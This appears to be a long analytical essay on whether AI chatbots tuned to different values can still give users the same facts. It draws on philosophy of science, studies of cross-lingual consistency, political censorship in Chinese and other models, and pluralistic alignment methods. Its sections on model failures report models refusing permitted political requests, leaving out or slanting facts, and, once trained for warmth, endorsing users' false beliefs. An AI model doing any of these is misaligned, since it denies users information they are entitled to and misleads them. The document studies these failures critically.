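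Douglas raises the more difficult problem that scientists have to take such risks long before they can state a probability. They do so, for example, when they choose a standard for statistical significance. A stricter standard produces fewer false alarms but more misses, and only a better test, such as a larger study, can reduce both. Rudner cites a statistics textbook that says there is "nothing sacred" about the usual standards. *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values* (Hicks, Magnus and Wright, 2019) adds that no formal method can remove these trade-offs.

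How researchers classify data can matter just as much. Suppose researchers expose 50 rats to a chemical and compare them with 50 unexposed rats. They find clear tumours in 12 of the exposed rats and 6 of the others, and another 6 exposed rats have growths that might be tumours. The difference between 12 and 6 is too small to pass the usual 5 per cent significance test, but if the researchers count the doubtful growths as tumours, the difference between 18 and 6 passes easily. A pathologist who worries more about missing a cancer risk has more reason to count them.

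Researchers could publish both counts, as Jeffrey's approach would suggest, but a study may involve many such choices, and an ordinary reader can't review them all. Douglas argues that scientists therefore have to weigh the consequences themselves, especially since people treat what scientists say as authoritative. Many people treat chatbots that way too. The philosopher Isaac Levi tried to limit the role of values by separating decisions about what to believe from those about how to act. That distinction is hard to apply to a chatbot, because someone who asks whether the water is safe is usually thinking of drinking it.

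Different versions of an AI system can still agree on the facts despite these hidden judgements. If two chatbots rely on the same rat study, both depend on the pathologist's choice and will report the same result. A fact can depend on a value judgement and still be shared, as long as everyone accepts that judgement or at least knows about it. Values still aren't evidence. Douglas agrees with Hempel that wanting a chemical to be harmless doesn't make it more likely to be harmless.

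### Misleading people with true statements

An answer can also mislead without making a false statement or getting a probability wrong. Hannah Arendt, a German-born political theorist, discusses the freedom to arrange facts in "Truth and Politics", an essay in *Between Past and Future*. She retells a story about Georges Clemenceau, France's prime minister at the end of the First World War. When someone asked him whom future historians would blame for the war, he said he didn't know, but he was certain they wouldn't say that Belgium invaded Germany. Arendt concludes that each generation may rearrange the facts to suit its own perspective but may not alter them.

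Rearranging facts can still do a lot of damage. An account of August 1914 might read, "Germany asked Belgium to let its army through and offered to pay for any damage. Belgium refused. Its soldiers blew up bridges and fired on German troops." Every sentence is true, but a reader who knew nothing else might blame Belgium, because the account leaves out the German invasion. Arendt's rule against altering facts doesn't clearly forbid such an account.

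The same thing can happen with the question about China. A chatbot could correctly tell users that China has nine legal political parties, but lead them to believe that the parties compete for power if it doesn't add that the other eight accept the Communist Party's leadership.

Developers could detect some of these omissions without agreeing on values. They could show readers an answer and ask them which army crossed the border, or whether another party could win power in China. If many readers answered incorrectly after reading one version's answer, developers would need to change that version. But such a test covers only the questions its designers think of. When a user writes "Tell me about China", developers can't tell from the request whether the user most needs to know about its elections, its economic growth or its prisons.

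The ideal of value-free science doesn't help here, because it allows values to influence the choice of topics. A researcher usually chooses a topic once per study, but a chatbot chooses several in every answer. Values also affect which facts are available to report. The Dutch study of young adults depended on registers that record which children live with same-sex couples, and a country that doesn't keep such records has no comparable figures. A chatbot there could give users every local statistic on family life without mentioning same-sex couples and their children.

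### What a divided society needs to share

A society may not need to separate facts from values perfectly. Arendt thought opinions could differ widely and still be legitimate as long as they respected factual truth. "Freedom of opinion is a farce unless factual information is guaranteed," she wrote. People who disagree about who was most to blame for the First World War can still argue usefully if they all know that Germany invaded Belgium.

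She was particularly worried that people would treat unwelcome facts as opinions. Her examples include Germany's support for Hitler and the Vatican's policies during the Second World War. A chatbot that replied "views differ" when asked who invaded Belgium would make this mistake, even if it sounded balanced. Developers who want to respect many cultures may be especially tempted by such answers.

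Arendt also points out that facts about events depend on witnesses and records. She thought erasing the invasion of Belgium from the record would take "a power monopoly over the entire civilized world". This is a reason to be cautious about having one company or government maintain one collection of facts for every AI system, since whoever controlled the collection could change it for everyone. Independent systems can disagree, but comparing them can also reveal their errors.

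In *Political Liberalism*, Rawls partly answered which facts citizens should rely on. He wrote that when they debate the most basic political questions, they should appeal to common-sense beliefs and to the methods and conclusions of science when these aren't controversial. By that standard, a chatbot could rely on the link between smoking and lung cancer but not on a single disputed survey of gay parents.

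It is hard to decide what counts as controversial. If any public dispute were enough, a well-funded group could remove a finding from public debate just by denying it, as American tobacco companies tried to do for decades with the link between smoking and lung cancer. It is more sensible to count only disputes among people who know the evidence. Someone must still decide who those people are, but a group can't make a finding controversial just by spending more on advertising.

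Rawls was more cautious about truth. He thought that the moral principles behind political power should be acceptable to all reasonable citizens and that political argument needn't call them true. In *The Insularity of the Reasonable*, Estlund (1998) objects that Rawls still has to explain why reasonable citizens should have a veto rather than some other group, such as redheads. Reasonable citizens' acceptance of this arrangement can't justify it, because that assumes their acceptance already matters. Estlund concludes that Rawls's theory has to present the requirement of acceptability to reasonable citizens as true, though it can avoid claims about truth everywhere else.

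Siscoe and Schaefer defend Rawls against Estlund, Joseph Raz and Joshua Cohen. Cohen thinks citizens can use an ordinary idea of truth in political argument without agreeing on a philosophical theory of what truth is. That seems right for most factual questions. Someone who asks how many people died in a famine wants the true number, or the best estimate of it, and a chatbot can provide it without requiring anyone to give up a religious or philosophical belief.

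Acceptability is a poor test for a shared factual basis. On its own, it would let in a falsehood that everyone found agreeable. Estlund suggests that Rawls may have wanted factual premises to be both true and acceptable. That would exclude falsehoods, but it would also let any reasonable group veto a true claim it disliked. Letting people veto the moral principles behind a law protects their freedom of conscience, but letting them veto a fact such as a death toll would mostly protect whoever was responsible for the deaths.

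### Disagreement about what counts as evidence

Common ground is harder to find when people disagree about what counts as evidence. *Public Deliberation, Public Reason, and Concern for Truth* gives an example from the Covid-19 pandemic. The American television host Laura Ingraham wasn't troubled that no clinical trials backed a treatment, and complained that scientists would demand a "double-blind controlled study" even to establish the colour of the sky. In a double-blind trial, neither patients nor doctors know who is getting the treatment, so their hopes are less likely to affect the results. Someone who trusts doctors' impressions and someone who insists on trials could agree on every patient's record and still disagree about whether a drug works.

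The American philosopher Robert Fogelin called a disagreement "deep" if the two sides lack the shared background they would need to settle it by argument. Many disputes look deeper than they are. People who dismiss trials of one drug may rely on trials when they take another, so it is fair to ask them how the two cases differ. The argument over Mark Regnerus's survey wasn't deep either. Both sides accepted survey statistics and argued about which families to compare, so later researchers could test how much that choice mattered.

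A geologist has much less in common with a believer who calculates from scripture that the Earth is 6,000 years old. Both of their chatbots could say that radiometric dating, which measures radioactive decay in rocks and meteorites, gives an age of about 4.5 billion years. The believer can accept that the method gives this result. But if the shared facts were only reports of what each method shows, they would present the Earth's age as one more opinion, which Arendt warned against.

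To state without qualification that the Earth is 4.5 billion years old, a developer has to claim that the geologist's methods are better, not just more widely accepted. This resembles Estlund's point about Rawls, since at some stage the developer has to claim that a standard is correct. There are good reasons to do so here, because dating methods based on radioactive elements with different decay rates give matching ages, which would be a strange coincidence if the methods were all badly wrong. A believer who treats scripture as the final authority may remain unconvinced, and will then see the shared facts as something that other people have imposed.

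### What each objection leaves in common

The objections do different amounts of damage at the three levels of sharing.

| Objection | Same factual statements | Same standards of evidence | Same selection and emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thick concepts | Possible for descriptions and for verdicts with a stated definition | Largely unaffected | Weakened, because these concepts guide what people notice |
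| Inductive risk | Possible for probabilities, but not always for yes-or-no answers | Possible for how to weigh evidence, but not for how much is enough | Largely unaffected |
| Misleading selection | Possible | Possible | Possible only where people agree on which questions an answer must cover |
| Deep disagreement | Possible if the statement names the method behind it | Fails | Fails where people also disagree about which evidence is worth reporting |

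A company that sells versions with different values could therefore promise that they will all make the same factual statements, but only if it controls how they phrase their answers. Each version would have to define loaded words and give probabilities where the evidence is uncertain. Users won't always want this. A parent who asks whether tap water is safe for a baby's bottle probably wants a yes or no, and the two towns' chatbots would still give different answers. They could avoid contradicting each other if both first stated the 30 per cent risk and then gave the yes or no as advice.

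## Do AI systems give the same facts everywhere?

AI systems often give people different facts even when nobody has set them to follow different values. A model may name the right composer when asked in English and the wrong one when asked in Japanese. Another may refuse to discuss a dissident whose life a rival model describes accurately.

Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, four of them Chinese, in 100 separate conversations each. Their examples from Chinese models illustrate several kinds of failure, which affect different levels of sharing:

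| Failure | Example | What the systems no longer share |
|---|---|---|
| False statement | Liu Xiaobo, who won the Nobel Peace Prize while in a Chinese prison, was "a Japanese scientist" | Factual statements |
| Refusal | The model apologises that it "can only provide objective information" | Factual statements, since it makes none |
| Different standard of proof | "No official information in China" shows that Wei Jingsheng is a democracy activist | Standards of evidence |
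| Omission | An account of internet censorship leaves out the Great Firewall, which blocks foreign websites | Selection of facts |
| Slanted selection | The same account stresses that the government protects people's information security | Selection and emphasis |

When an AI system refuses to answer, users can see that something is missing and look elsewhere, but an answer that omits facts gives them no sign of this. The answer about Wei is unusual because it uses official information as the test of truth, much as China's AI standard ties accuracy to "mainstream perception".

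### Scoring agreement between languages

The simplest way to score consistency is to ask a model the same questions in two languages and count the matching answers. But a model that makes the same mistakes in both languages would get full marks. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) avoids this by starting with the claims that a model judges correctly in English:

Directional consistency = 1 − P(wrong in the other language | right in English)

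If a model gets 80 claims right in English and 60 of those same claims right in Swahili, it scores 75 per cent. The score excludes claims that the model gets right only in Swahili.

A model can also give different answers to the same question within one language. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) therefore samples 20 answers to each question in each language and compares how often each answer appears. The study tested four models from recent families, including Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, and the answers of all four were still unstable across languages.

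von Rad, Arts and colleagues (2026), in *PolyFact*, set a stricter test, which counts a fact only if the model picks the right answer from four options in all 12 languages. Two small, older models passed for 1.7 and 5.3 per cent of the facts. The better one, Qwen 2.5, was right 54 per cent of the time in the nine larger languages and 42 per cent in Indonesian, Bengali and Swahili. If its success in each language had been independent of the others, it would have passed for only about 0.03 per cent of the facts. Its languages evidently share a lot of knowledge, but one weak language is enough to fail the test.

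### Why a model can know a fact in only one language

Some facts appear in training text in only one language. *ECLeKTic* (Goldman, Shaham and Malkin, 2025) collected questions whose answers have a Wikipedia article in only one of 12 languages. The best of the eight models tested struggled to answer in the other languages, even when they did well in the original one.

Missing text can't fully explain the differences between languages. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (Diskind, Trainin and colleagues, 2026) also used facts that Wikipedia covers in every language tested. Accuracy was 66.5 per cent in English and 64.4 per cent in French, but only 43.3 per cent in Arabic, 39.3 per cent in Japanese and 37.3 per cent in Chinese.

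The models often stored facts that they failed to produce in the language of the question. When a model made 13 attempts at a Japanese question, all in Japanese, at least one was right 68.5 per cent of the time. With one attempt in each of 13 languages, the figure rose to 86.2 per cent. Extra attempts raise the chance of a right answer in both cases, so the difference between the figures is better evidence of these stored facts than the second figure alone.

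According to von Rad and colleagues, earlier research suggests that a model may find the right answer in its middle layers but fail to express it correctly in the target language. *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (2025) links consistency across languages to whether a model connects the different names of a person or thing to one shared representation. A model that doesn't connect a film's Japanese title with its English one can't use what it learned under one title when asked about the other.

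Diskind and colleagues got better results by having models first consider which culture a fact came from and then reason in a language of their choice. This raised accuracy by about 15 points, compared with 6 or 7 for reasoning in the language of the question. More accurate models are bound to be more consistent, because two right answers agree. The researchers therefore calculated how much agreement to expect from better accuracy alone:

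Expected agreement = sum, over pairs that are both right, one right or both wrong, of (old rate of agreement in that group × new share of pairs in that group)

Agreement was 6 points higher than this when models reasoned in many languages and took a majority vote. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and a chatbot that searches the web could look up many of these facts. Most of these failures have nothing to do with values, so a company could build the same values into every version of its chatbot and still give its Japanese users worse information.

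### Disputed territory and war

Inconsistency between languages becomes political when a model's answers favour whichever side speaks the language of the question. For *This Land is {Your, My} Land* (2024), Bryan Li, Samar Haider and Chris Callison-Burch asked models which country each of 251 disputed territories belongs to, using the languages of the countries that claim it. A model might assign the Spratly Islands to China in Chinese and to the Philippines in Tagalog. In a follow-up, Li and colleagues gave models Wikipedia articles to read before answering. Articles in several languages made the answers more consistent and less biased than articles in the language of the question alone.

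Saying that a territory "belongs to" a country can mean that the country controls it or that it rightfully owns it, so the phrase combines description and judgement, as thick concepts do. Versions of a chatbot that disagree about who owns a territory could still all report who governs it, who claims it and which governments recognise the claim. *A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs* (2025) tests models first on verifiable facts and then on East Asian disputes, which helps to distinguish ignorance from political bias.

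An evaluator's position can affect the scoring, as a test on Taiwan's status shows. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (Ko, 2026) put ten questions to 17 models in Chinese and English. Ko is a member of Taiwan's parliament. An answer passes only if it acknowledges the sovereignty and self-governance of the Republic of China, Taiwan's official name. It fails automatically if it contains certain phrases, including "One China principle". An accurate account of relations between Taiwan and China could therefore fail for explaining Beijing's position.

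Ko reports that 15 of the 17 models showed language bias. But at least two of those 15 had the same score in both languages. Llama 3.3 passed nine questions in each, and Qwen3 Max passed none. Because DeepSeek Chat passed five questions in Chinese and one in English, Ko also suggests that Chinese companies intentionally train their models to spread propaganda in English. But with only ten questions, even a gap of four in the same direction would arise by chance about one time in eight. The evidence is stronger that at least some models can be consistent on this subject, since GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o Mini passed every question in both languages.

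Death tolls are a clearer case of conflicting facts, because two different figures for the same airstrike can't both be right. In 2025 Christoph Steinert and Daniel Kazenwadel reported that GPT-3.5 estimated about a third fewer deaths from airstrikes when asked in the attacker's language than when asked in the language of the people attacked. They compared Hebrew with Arabic, and Turkish with Kurdish.

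More recent models still vary by language in their judgements of the war in Ukraine. In *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) had three models from 2026 rate their agreement with ten pairs of opposing statements in 112 languages. The score is average agreement with the pro-Russian statements minus average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian ones, so it can range from −100 to 100. The models leaned towards Ukraine in every language, but the score was −70 in Ukrainian, −45 in Russian and −43 in Mandarin. Most of the statements concern blame and justification, so the study measures values more than facts.

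Chupilkin also reports that the public tends to view Russia more favourably in countries whose languages got more Russia-leaning answers (a correlation of 0.57 across 35 countries). Chupilkin suggests that wartime propaganda may have entered the training text. Models' poor command of small languages could also explain part of the pattern, because it makes their ratings less decisive. The Central African Republic is the most Russia-leaning country on the list, with an average of −38 for its official languages, French and Sango. Sango alone scored −27, which implies about −49 for French, slightly more pro-Ukrainian than the average country. The country's position is therefore due entirely to Sango, which has very little text online.

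Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models*, also paired each claim with its reverse, so that a model inclined to agree with everything wouldn't look biased. On tensions between the United States and China, every model, including the American ones, leaned more towards China in Mandarin than in English. The maker's country, the language and the subject mattered about equally. A Taiwanese politician and a team mostly from Tsinghua University in Beijing have therefore both found that a model's position can depend on the language.

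### Chinese models on Chinese politics

When Pan and Xu asked their questions in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused 60 per cent of them, DeepSeek's about 36 per cent and Baidu's 32 per cent. The five American models refused between 0 and 2.8 per cent.

The gap in accuracy looks smaller, but a model that refuses most questions, as Baichuan did, has fewer chances to make mistakes. About 22 per cent of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, meaning that they missed the key components of the correct answer, compared with 8 per cent of Baichuan's and 6 to 10 per cent of the American models'. If these percentages include refusals in the total, about a fifth of the answers Baichuan did give were completely inaccurate, and about a third of DeepSeek's.

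Pan and Xu suspect that the companies were complying with Chinese content rules. Weak technology would cause failures on all subjects, but the gap in refusals was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions. Chinese training text would mainly affect answers in Chinese, but the country where a model was made mattered more than the language. Zhipu's model, released before the 2023 rules took effect, refused only 10 per cent of the questions. Pan and Xu acknowledge that these comparisons can't prove the cause.

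Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* describes a test by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. CAISI asked AI models 190 open questions on Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, and checked the answers for misleading Communist Party narratives. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that DeepSeek V3.1 matched these narratives in 5 per cent of its English answers and 12 per cent of its Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3 per cent for the American models.

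NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's models repeated "four times as many" Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did, though the ratio is closer to two for V3.1 in English. CAISI also tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with a larger set of questions. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* reports that the model matched about 26 per cent of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7 per cent in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic.

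CAISI has an interest in the outcome. Its instructions include looking for "malign foreign influence" in rival countries' AI, and its DeepSeek announcement quotes the Commerce Secretary calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". Its test checks only for Chinese narratives, so a model that repeated American government falsehoods would lose no points. Still, Pan and Xu, who work at American universities, found similar failures with a different method. CAISI's report on a newer model, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, covers only capability and cost, so it doesn't show whether the problem has changed.

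Some European organisations have found that Chinese models also slant answers about other countries. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* reports that Kimi and DeepSeek put official Chinese framing into answers about foreign politics, more often in Mandarin than in English. Estonia's foreign intelligence service accuses DeepSeek of concealing key information about Estonian security, according to CEPA, an American think tank. The non-profit Policy Genome ran an audit with seven questions about the war in Ukraine. StopFake, a Ukrainian fact-checking group, reports that DeepSeek's answers were largely accurate in English and Ukrainian, but that several in Russian endorsed Kremlin talking points.

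### Russian, American, European and Gulf models

Models from outside China also withhold information. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) compares how often models refuse to describe political figures. Two Russian models, GigaChat and YandexGPT, refused most often in Russian and about people born in Russia, which suggests that their makers had a domestic audience in mind. Google's Gemini, with the safety filters of its public app, refused most often about people from the United States and other developed countries. Mistral's French model, like YandexGPT and Qwen, was among those that more often wrote refusals in their own words. In some of these refusals, the model only said that it didn't know the person.

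Image generators can fail by blocking too much or by inventing events. *Generic visuality of war* (2025) compares Russia's Kandinsky with the American Midjourney on prompts about the war in Ukraine. Kandinsky blocked 49 per cent of the prompts, including some that used the Kremlin's own word, "liberation", so its users may lack pictures of real events. Midjourney blocked none and produced pictures of events that never happened, such as a Russian occupation of Kyiv, which its users may mistake for real.

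American models may also apply foreign speech laws to people who don't live under them. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) covers ten models, most of them American. The researchers sent the requests from an internet address in Australia. The board's *An Export We Don't Want* reports that models refused to write political criticism 34 per cent of the time for countries that punish such speech and 14 per cent of the time for freer ones. Meta created and funds the board, and some of the models were Meta's.

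In *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, Osmonbekov (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4 refused every request for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping but wrote every one about Donald Trump. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the requests for political material, so such refusals aren't inevitable. A model that won't write a flyer about Xi might still answer factual questions about him, but the study didn't test that.

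The clearest evidence on Gulf models comes from Buyl and colleagues' study, where the two most nationalist models, Jais and Silma, probably differed from Western ones mainly in which facts they chose and how they phrased them. The choice of facts can also matter when a question doesn't mention politics. *Democratic or Authoritarian* (Guzman Piedrahita, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models from the United States, China and France to name role models of 222 nationalities, and the models often named authoritarian figures. A student who asks for a Libyan role model and gets Muammar Gaddafi may not hear about his prisons, even if everything the model says about him is true.

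### Does changing a model's values change its accuracy?

A model's cultural values and its political omissions don't always go together. Luther and Brown found that DeepSeek's models answer Hofstede's questionnaire much as Americans do. But the models leave out facts about China that American models report.

A model can also learn another model's skills without learning its censorship. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes an experiment in which the American company CTGT trained a new model on answers from DeepSeek V4 Flash. When asked about detention camps for Uyghurs, DeepSeek's model denied that there was evidence of them, while the new model answered that the evidence shows the state held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities". CTGT tested only one pair of models, and it sells models made by this method, though none of those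 are derived from Chinese models.

These cases don't show what happens when someone changes a model's values on purpose. In *The political preferences of LLMs*, Rozado (2024) moved models to chosen political positions with only modest amounts of training data.

To test whether a model's accuracy depends on its values, researchers could train one version to be conservative and another to be progressive. If both versions became worse at everything, including chemistry, crude training would be the cause, and a better method might avoid the damage. If each became worse mainly at recognising facts that embarrass its own side, the cause would be more specific to its politics.

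In 2023, Shangbin Feng and colleagues continued training small models on left-leaning or right-leaning text, then taught them to detect misinformation. The left-leaning models were better at spotting misinformation from right-leaning outlets than from left-leaning ones, and the right-leaning models showed the opposite pattern. General damage from the extra training can't explain these opposite errors. But partisan texts differ in their factual claims as well as their values, and the models may have learned both.

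Instructions avoid this problem because they add no new texts to a model's training. In 2025 Saloni Dash and colleagues gave eight models political and other identities through prompts. One task came from research on how people's politics affect their reading of evidence. In an earlier human study, Dan Kahan and colleagues had used figures like these:

| Cities | Crime fell | Crime rose | Share where crime fell |
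|---|---|---|---|
| With a ban on carrying concealed handguns | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Without a ban | 107 | 21 | 84% |

Crime fell in 223 cities with the ban, which makes the ban look successful, but it fell in a higher share of the cities without one. Models assigned a political identity were up to 90 per cent more likely to interpret evidence on gun control correctly when the right answer suited their assigned politics. They could evidently do the arithmetic, but applied it less reliably when the answer didn't suit those politics. They were also up to 9 per cent worse than models without assigned identities at telling true headlines from false ones. Instructions meant to reduce these biases mostly failed.

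Part of the effect may be imitation, since real partisans misread such tables too. A model told to be a conservative or a progressive may copy their mistakes along with their values. A developer could instead tell the model to read the evidence as accurately as possible and apply conservative or progressive values only to its advice. Simple corrections failed, which suggests that developers should test whether a model can do this before relying on it.

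Some values affect accuracy more directly. In 2025, Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues trained five models to be warmer and more empathetic. The models' error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points on tasks such as medical questions, and they were more likely to endorse a user's false belief, especially if the user sounded sad. Versions trained in the same way to be cold didn't show the same decline in accuracy. The warm models kept their scores on standard tests of knowledge, so the training hadn't erased the facts. They behaved more like Berlin's imagined person who thinks the truth can be too painful. A chatbot that puts comfort ahead of correction will sometimes give false answers, however carefully its developers train it. Holding a view on same-sex marriage doesn't create this conflict unless the chatbot also puts defending that view ahead of accuracy.

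Training for truthfulness can also shift a model's politics. In 2024 Suyash Fulay and colleagues trained reward models, which score a chatbot's possible answers, to prefer true statements to false ones. The reward models tended to score left-leaning political statements higher than right-leaning ones, and the gap was wider for larger models. The gap was widest on subjects such as climate, energy and labour unions, and small or reversed on taxes and the death penalty.

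The link may be partly real on climate, because someone who accepts that people are warming the planet has a reason to support measures against it. It is harder to see how learning general facts would make a model favour labour unions. That preference may come from patterns in the wording of the training data, or from the pretrained model, since Christian and colleagues later found that reward models inherit some of their preferences from pretraining. Developers could try to remove such a preference without losing accuracy. But making a model less sure that people are causing the warming, for the sake of political balance, would make it less accurate.

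## Ways of combining one model with many sets of values

A company that wants one model to serve both Sweden and Nigeria has to decide what the model should do when users disagree about something like same-sex marriage, and how to get it to do that. Either choice can change the facts that users receive, even if the company only meant to change the model's values.

### Three aims for a model with many users

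Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, review 70 works and distinguish three aims.

A model that follows Overton pluralism presents the range of reasonable views on a question. If asked whether the state should allow same-sex marriage, it would set out the equality argument for it, the religious arguments against it, and perhaps the case for civil unions as a compromise. The name comes from Joseph Overton, an American policy analyst who studied which ideas the public will consider at a given time.

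Steerable pluralism means that a model faithfully follows a chosen view. If a Catholic school chooses Church teaching, the model should answer as a well-informed Catholic teacher would, not as an outsider's caricature of one.

Distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as a population does. Wu and Bodhwani state the condition as:

P_model(y | x, g) ≈ P_human(y | x, g)

Here x is a question, y is an answer and g is the group to match. By Pew's figures, the model would favour same-sex marriage in about 92 of every 100 Swedish conversations and 2 of every 100 Nigerian ones. Matching a group's answers in this way is useful for predicting how a public will react, but it's an odd rule for a chatbot, because each user sees only one of the answers.

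The matching condition also treats facts and values alike. Suppose a third of a country's people wrongly believe its law allows same-sex marriage. A model matched to that population would give a third of its users that wrong answer. Developers would have to limit the condition to questions of value, so they would need a way to distinguish those from questions of fact.

The other two aims are easier to combine with shared facts. An Overton answer can state the facts once and then present the different views, though it has to correct any false claims those views rest on. With steerable pluralism, the developer must decide whether representing a group faithfully includes repeating its factual mistakes. For example, a chatbot that speaks for people who believe the Earth is 6,000 years old could describe their moral views accurately without endorsing that belief.

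### A perfect total with every group wrong

Wu and Bodhwani use a simple example to show how a model can match a whole population and misrepresent everyone in it. Two groups of equal size answer a yes-or-no question. In one group 80 per cent say yes, and in the other 20 per cent do. The model reverses them. If the groups were secular and religious citizens and the question were about same-sex marriage, the results would look like this:

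| | People in favour | Model's answers in favour | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular citizens | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Religious citizens | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Whole population | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The distance is half the sum of the absolute differences across all possible answers. For the secular group, that is ½ × (|0.8 − 0.2| + |0.2 − 0.8|) = 0.6, on a scale from 0 to 1. For the whole population it is 0, because ½ × 0.8 + ½ × 0.2 and ½ × 0.2 + ½ × 0.8 both equal 0.5, so a government that checked only the national average would approve this model.

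The example proves only that such errors are possible. Checking every group would reveal them, but researchers know less about smaller groups. A survey of 1,000 Nigerians would include only about 20 supporters of same-sex marriage, too few to describe what such people think about anything else.

Of the 70 works, 29 both state an aim and test it against the views of a defined group of people. Seven of these test steerable pluralism by country, and ten test distributional pluralism by country. None tests Overton pluralism by country, and the four that test it use a population as a whole. Wu and Bodhwani caution that their search wasn't exhaustive, but the gap means there is little evidence on whether a chatbot adapted for Nigeria would show its users the range of views that Nigerians hold.

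Such a test would also need a rule for which views belong in the range. If only popular views qualified, a Nigerian version could leave out the case for same-sex marriage. An Overton model therefore needs a standard of reasonableness that doesn't depend on popularity, and people in different countries may not agree on one.

### Instructions, extra training and local documents

The easiest technique is to write a system prompt, such as "Reflect the values of Nigerian families". If a user asks whether to attend a nephew's wedding to another man, a model with this instruction would give more weight to what the relatives will think. The deployer can publish the instruction so that outsiders can read it.

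But the instruction doesn't specify where values end and facts begin, so it could also change how the model interprets research on the children of same-sex couples. Assigned political identities had this kind of effect in experiments by Saloni Dash and colleagues.

The content of the prompt matters too. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (Dang, Kieu and Masud, 2026) uses detailed national profiles of Denmark, India, Mexico and Vietnam, written from the World Values Survey. For each question, the profile gives the answer option nearest the country's average. This can produce a profile with views that nobody holds. If half a country thinks homosexuality is never justifiable (1 on the survey's scale) and the other half thinks it always is (10), the profile will give an answer near the middle.

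Local fine-tuning is further post-training on examples of good local answers, which produces a separate version of the model for one country. The training can also change answers on subjects the examples don't cover. If every Nigerian example about marriage appeals to religious duty, the model may start to bring religion into questions about contraception, where users also need medical facts. Developers have to check for such changes by asking the model the same factual questions before and after the training, both on subjects the examples cover and on others, because nobody can find the changes by reading the model's internal numbers.

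With retrieval from local sources, schools and ministries can all use the same model, but each chooses the documents on which the model bases its answers. Outdated documents can lead to wrong answers. Estonia has allowed same-sex marriage since January 2024, so a school chatbot that relied on a 2022 textbook would get the law wrong. Such an error is fairly easy to catch, because the chatbot can show which passage it used. It is harder to notice when the documents are all accurate but all come from one side. Including articles in several languages would help, as it did when Bryan Li and colleagues tested models on disputed territories.

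### Several community models behind one chatbot

Shangbin Feng and colleagues proposed a more elaborate design, Modular Pluralism, in 2024. A large general model works with several small ones, each of which has had extra training on text from one community. The small models comment on a user's question, and the large model uses the comments differently depending on the aim:

- For an Overton answer, it combines all the comments into one reply.
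- For a steerable answer, it picks the comment from the community that best fits the requested view and bases its reply on that.
- For a distributional answer, it works out how likely each reply is in light of each comment, and the system then averages these results, giving larger communities more weight.

Developers only have to train another small model to add a community. A Nigerian version could draw on separate models for Muslims, Pentecostal Christians and secular Nigerians. A model for gay Nigerians would be much harder to build, because they risk prison for their relationships and have good reason not to write about them in public.

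The small models reproduce their communities' factual claims as well as their values. A model trained on conservative religious text may cite Regnerus's survey without mentioning the criticism of it. When the large model writes an Overton answer, its input includes comments from other communities, which may contain the criticism. When it writes a steerable answer, it relies on one comment and may just repeat the claim.

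A developer could reduce this risk by having the large model first list the relevant facts, without input from any community. The small models would then comment on what to do about those facts, and could add factual claims only with a source the large model had checked. Every community's version would start from the same list, though the large model would still choose which facts were relevant, and the process would need more computing.

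### Steering a model from the inside

Activation steering changes a model while it is running. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Dang and colleagues looked for a pattern in these numbers that corresponds to a cultural value. They had Google's Gemini draft two-option dilemmas and kept 600. In the paper's example, a company considers replacing religious holidays with ones employees choose for themselves.

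For half of the dilemmas, the researchers recorded a model's activations when the text ended with the more secular option and when it ended with the more traditional one. They subtracted one set of numbers from the other and averaged the differences. The result, v, is a direction in the model's internal numbers. Adding it to the activations h, multiplied by a chosen strength α, pushes the model's choices towards secular values:

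h′ = h + αv

A negative α pushes them towards traditional ones. The researchers built a similar direction for the survey's other axis, from survival to self-expression, and tested both on the remaining 300 dilemmas.

Steering a model along one axis also moved it along the other. Dang and colleagues measure this with an entanglement ratio:

E = size of the unintended movement ÷ size of the intended movement

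When one axis was adjusted, the models also moved about three-quarters as far on the other. The average ratio was 0.72 for Llama, 0.77 for Gemma and 0.81 for Qwen, where 0 would mean complete control over each axis. Adding a national profile to the prompt lowered the ratio to 0.53 for Llama but made little difference for the others.

In the survey, attitudes to homosexuality count towards the self-expression axis, while attitudes to abortion, the importance of God and national pride count towards the secular one. A developer who used this method to make a model more accepting of same-sex couples would therefore probably also make it more accepting of abortion and less religious. People's values are linked in a similar way, with a correlation of 0.47 between the two axes across countries, but there are many exceptions. Russians, for instance, are fairly secular but put security well ahead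 of self-expression. A developer who tried to steer a model towards Russian values would be working against the link it had learned between the two axes.

Dang and colleagues also gave the models 1,000 questions from a standard test of knowledge. These are the percentages of correct answers, averaged over the four target countries:

| | Llama 3.2 | Qwen 3 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 58.5 | 73.4 | 60.8 |
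| National profile in the prompt | 59.8 | 71.9 | 56.2 |
| Steering | 56.1 | 70.7 | 56.4 |
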